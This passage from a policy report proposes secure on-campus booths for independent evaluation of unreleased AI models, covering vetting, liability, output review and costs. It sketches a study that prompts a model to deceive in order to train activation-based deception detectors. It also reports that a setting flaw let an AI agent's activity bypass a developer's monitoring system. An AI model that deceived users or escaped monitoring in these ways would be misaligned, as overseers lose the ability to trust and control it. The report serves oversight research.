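| Any work on an unreleased model, or on a model without its safeguards | Certified access point |
| Work with source code, training methods or live internal systems | Developer's safe room |

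Researchers could always choose a stricter place than the table requires. A project that combined several kinds of work would need the strictest place only for the parts that use restricted material. The ONS applies the strictest level to the whole project because matched records are hard to separate again, but experiments on two models are usually easy to keep apart.

The third row covers a wide range of risks. A researcher testing whether an unreleased model flatters its users could work under a camera, with reviewers checking the footage once a week. Someone testing whether a model without safeguards helps with cyberattacks would need a person watching the session live. Tests intended to produce instructions for mass-casualty weapons should take place in the safe room of a developer or a government institute, where specialists can decide what to keep, and not in a university library.

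The bottom row shows why a booth can't replace on-site assessment. During its first visit to Anthropic, METR found that changing one software setting made an AI agent's activity bypass the monitoring system. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. To find a flaw like that, an assessor needs access to live systems and conversations with the engineers who built them, which a terminal in Edinburgh doesn't provide.

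Developers, like data owners, would be tempted to choose the strictest place for everything. A developer that wants a stricter place than the ladder specifies should have to justify it in writing, and the independent body would then decide.

### Accrediting rooms and people

That body would inspect each room once on behalf of every developer. It would vet researchers, train the coordinators and test their passport checks from time to time.

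It should also define who counts as independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, is a reasonable starting point. The developer shouldn't own or govern the evaluating organisation, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what the evaluators find.

OpenAI reviews and approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends. A developer needs some say, because it may know that an applicant has just accepted a job with a competitor. But if it can reject anyone without explanation, critical researchers will soon stop applying. The developer could instead have ten working days to object on grounds of security or conflict of interest, and the body would publish the number of objections from each developer. Researchers who saw unreleased models could also agree not to join a competitor for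 a fixed period. American law already imposes a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work from the banks they supervised.

Five developers seem unlikely to accept one standard at first. OpenAI doesn't even have the same terms with all four of its assessors. But METR persuaded four companies to join a common assessment in early 2026, which required them to share far more than a room design. A standard is more likely to succeed if it covers only the room, the people and the procedure for disputes, and lets each developer keep its own research system. Two developers would be enough to start.

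If several developers were involved, the body's own staff could carry one company's methods to another. Each developer's work should therefore have its own clean team, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as people who can see confidential information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

Liability is harder to settle. If a researcher photographs an unreleased model's replies, the developer may want compensation from the university that hosted the booth. No university could insure itself for the value of a frontier model, and most would refuse to host if they had to. A workable contract would make each organisation responsible for what it controls, up to a limit that it can insure:

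- The host pays if its coordinator admits the wrong person.
- The researcher's employer pays if the researcher deliberately breaks the rules.
- The independent body pays if it approved a room that failed its own standard.
- The developer bears everything else, including a theft of weights through its research system.

The last item is reasonable, though it may look harsh, because the developer designs that system and sets the limit on outgoing data, and nobody else could prevent the theft.

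The contract also has to cover court orders. Charnock and colleagues mention that an American court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Someone suing the developer could be just as interested in a university's notes on a dangerous model. The contract should require the university to tell the developer about any demand for the notes, unless the law forbids it, so that the developer can ask the court to keep them confidential.

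### Checking outputs without giving the developer a veto

Someone has to check results before they leave the system, and whoever does can block a finding. If the developer did the checking, it could refuse to release a chart that shows its model lying, which would give it an effective veto over the paper even without a formal one.

The independent body should therefore make the decision. Its staff probably won't recognise every trade secret, so the developer would see each request and have five working days to object. Numbers and charts below an agreed size could leave automatically if the developer didn't object. A person would need to look at example texts, detectors and other reusable files.

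The finished paper would go through one more review. The forum's letter allows redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only within a time limit. Thirty days seems long enough for most papers. A flaw that attackers could exploit might justify 90 days, to give the developer time to fix it. After that, the researchers could publish even if the developer disagreed with their conclusions, and they could say where a redaction had weakened the evidence.

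Existing agreements come close to this in places. Transluce and Apollo Research can explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about internal-only models, a ban that would defeat the purpose of a booth for studying them. A developer may reasonably want to keep such a model's existence secret until release. The fair solution is to set a fixed date, perhaps six months after the study, when the researchers may publish even if the model hasn't been released.

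Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before publication. Such clauses may help persuade a nervous company to join a first pilot, but a permanent scheme shouldn't include them, because the developers most likely to withdraw would be those with the worst results.

### A six-week study of deception

Suppose two researchers in Edinburgh want to know whether they can tell from an unreleased model's activations when it is deceiving someone. They have to work in a booth at their own university, because only released models can be studied from an approved office. They use the booth three days a week, which gives them 18 sessions, or 117 hours in total.

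Before the first session, they develop the method on an open-weight model. They write 5,000 factual questions, each with one set of instructions to answer honestly and another that gives the model a reason to mislead, for example by casting it as a salesman with a faulty car to sell.

In the first week they run both versions on the unreleased model and keep the activations at the last word of each answer. These take up 3.2 MB per answer, or 32 GB for all 10,000 answers, and stay on the developer's system.

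Over the next two weeks they train a detector for each layer on 4,000 of the questions and test it on the other 1,000. The detector could score well just by recognising salesmen, so they also test it on a different kind of deception, such as a model hiding a mistake in its code.

In weeks four and five, the researchers weaken the activation pattern that the detector found and count how often the model still gives a false answer. They repeat this with random patterns of the same size. If false answers become rarer only when they weaken the detector's pattern, that pattern probably helps to cause the deception. They spend the last week repeating surprising results and requesting outputs: about 25 tables and charts, a few sets of example answers and one 32 KB detector.

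The costs below are rough assumptions, intended only to show the order of magnitude.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Desk, running costs and check-in | 18 sessions at £64 | £1,150 |
| Output checks | 30 outputs, two checkers, an hour each at £50 | £3,000 |
| Researchers' time | Two people for six weeks at £30 an hour | £13,500 |
| Developer's engineers and security staff | 25 days at £800 | £20,000 |
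| Computing | 16 processors for six weeks at £2 an hour each | £32,000 |
| Total | | About £70,000 |

The desk accounts for less than 2% of the total, while the developer's staff and computing together account for about three-quarters. Computing is the most uncertain item. If it cost £5 an hour, the total would be about £118,000, while using the processors only a quarter of the time would reduce the total to about £46,000. Having someone watch all 18 sessions live would add roughly £2,900.

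OpenAI is paying for the computing in Transluce's pilot, so there is a precedent for charging the developer. But the engineers' time matters more than the money. A developer may be willing to donate £32,000 of computing but not to take a good engineer off other work for five weeks.

### Whether a visit or a remote service would be cheaper

A visit to San Francisco would cost the two researchers about £17,000 in travel and accommodation, assuming flights at £800 each and rooms at £180 a night. After subtracting the cost of the desk, the study would cost about 22% more there than in Edinburgh. Working in Edinburgh would therefore save money, but hardly enough to justify building a network, and a researcher who lives near the developer's office would save nothing.

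During the visit, a researcher who gets an odd result from the detector may also be able to ask the engineer who trained the model about it. Researchers using the booth in Edinburgh would have to send the question through the developer's liaison officer and might wait days for an answer.

For many academics, the time away is the bigger obstacle. Someone who teaches every week or has small children may be unable to spend six weeks in California but could manage three days a week on campus. The booth is most useful to these people, including many who understand statistics or psychology better than the specialist assessors do and do not want to work for an AI company.

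Remote access from an approved office would be the cheapest option. It would save the £1,150 for the desk and let the researchers check overnight jobs early in the morning, so only security could justify using a booth instead. Charnock and colleagues argue that remote evaluations expose login details over the internet, and that on-site work allows stronger physical controls. A booth provides some of those controls, but a managed laptop with a fingerprint reader does too.

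For a released model and harmless prompts, a remote service like NDIF is clearly the better choice. Enclaves suit a fixed set of secret prompts. The booth is then needed only for exploratory work on unreleased or unprotected models, by people who can't move to the developer's city. This use is narrow, and a laptop with a strict contract might be enough for some of it.

### Whether enough projects would come

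A booth open five days a week for 48 weeks has 240 slots a year, enough for 13 studies of this size. Twenty studies a year would fill one and a half booths, so a network on the scale of the SafePods would be mostly empty. There may be fewer than 20 at first, because few outside teams have both the skills and an approved question, and each study also needs a developer's engineers.

Starting with existing rooms would make sense, because most SafePods probably have enough free slots for a team that wants three days a week. The new body would have to inspect the chosen booths and install a separate terminal. The hosts and the network's data services would also have to agree that AI researchers can share the space. Two booths in cities with strong AI groups would be enough for a trial.

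It would be harder to find enough work for the body itself. Five employees at £80,000 each would cost £400,000 a year. That adds £20,000 to each study if there are 20 a year, which is more than the trip to San Francisco, or £4,000 if there are 100. A new organisation would therefore be poor value if it existed only for booths. It would make more sense to give the work to a body that also vetted on-site assessors and settled their disputes, since the assessors need the same background checks and independence rules.

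Funding for that wider work is growing. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The body's £400,000 would be well under 1% of the two companies' expected annual spending on evaluation capacity. But if the money came directly from one developer, the body would depend on a company whose objections it had to judge. A levy on all participating developers, or public money, would be safer.

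### Why a developer would join

No law requires a developer to connect its models to a booth, and developers can already point to METR and the others when asked about outside scrutiny. A developer that joined would risk embarrassing findings that its competitors could avoid by staying out. Charnock and colleagues warn that the same problem could reduce the number of developers willing to take part in voluntary on-site assessments.

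A developer still has some reasons to join. It would get work from specialists it couldn't hire, and it might be warned before release about a fault that would be expensive later. A paper from a university that chose its own question is also more convincing than one from a contractor. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and a booth could help them show that they meant it.

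These incentives might be enough for a trial with one released model, where the developer has little to lose. They probably aren't enough for unreleased models, which are the main reason for having a booth. OpenAI took about two months to retreat from the access Altman promised in September, and no rule prevented it. A government that wanted lasting access for academics would need to make it a condition of something developers value, such as a public contract or subsidised computing power. It could let each developer choose a booth, a remote service or a visit, provided researchers could do the same experiments and publish the results.
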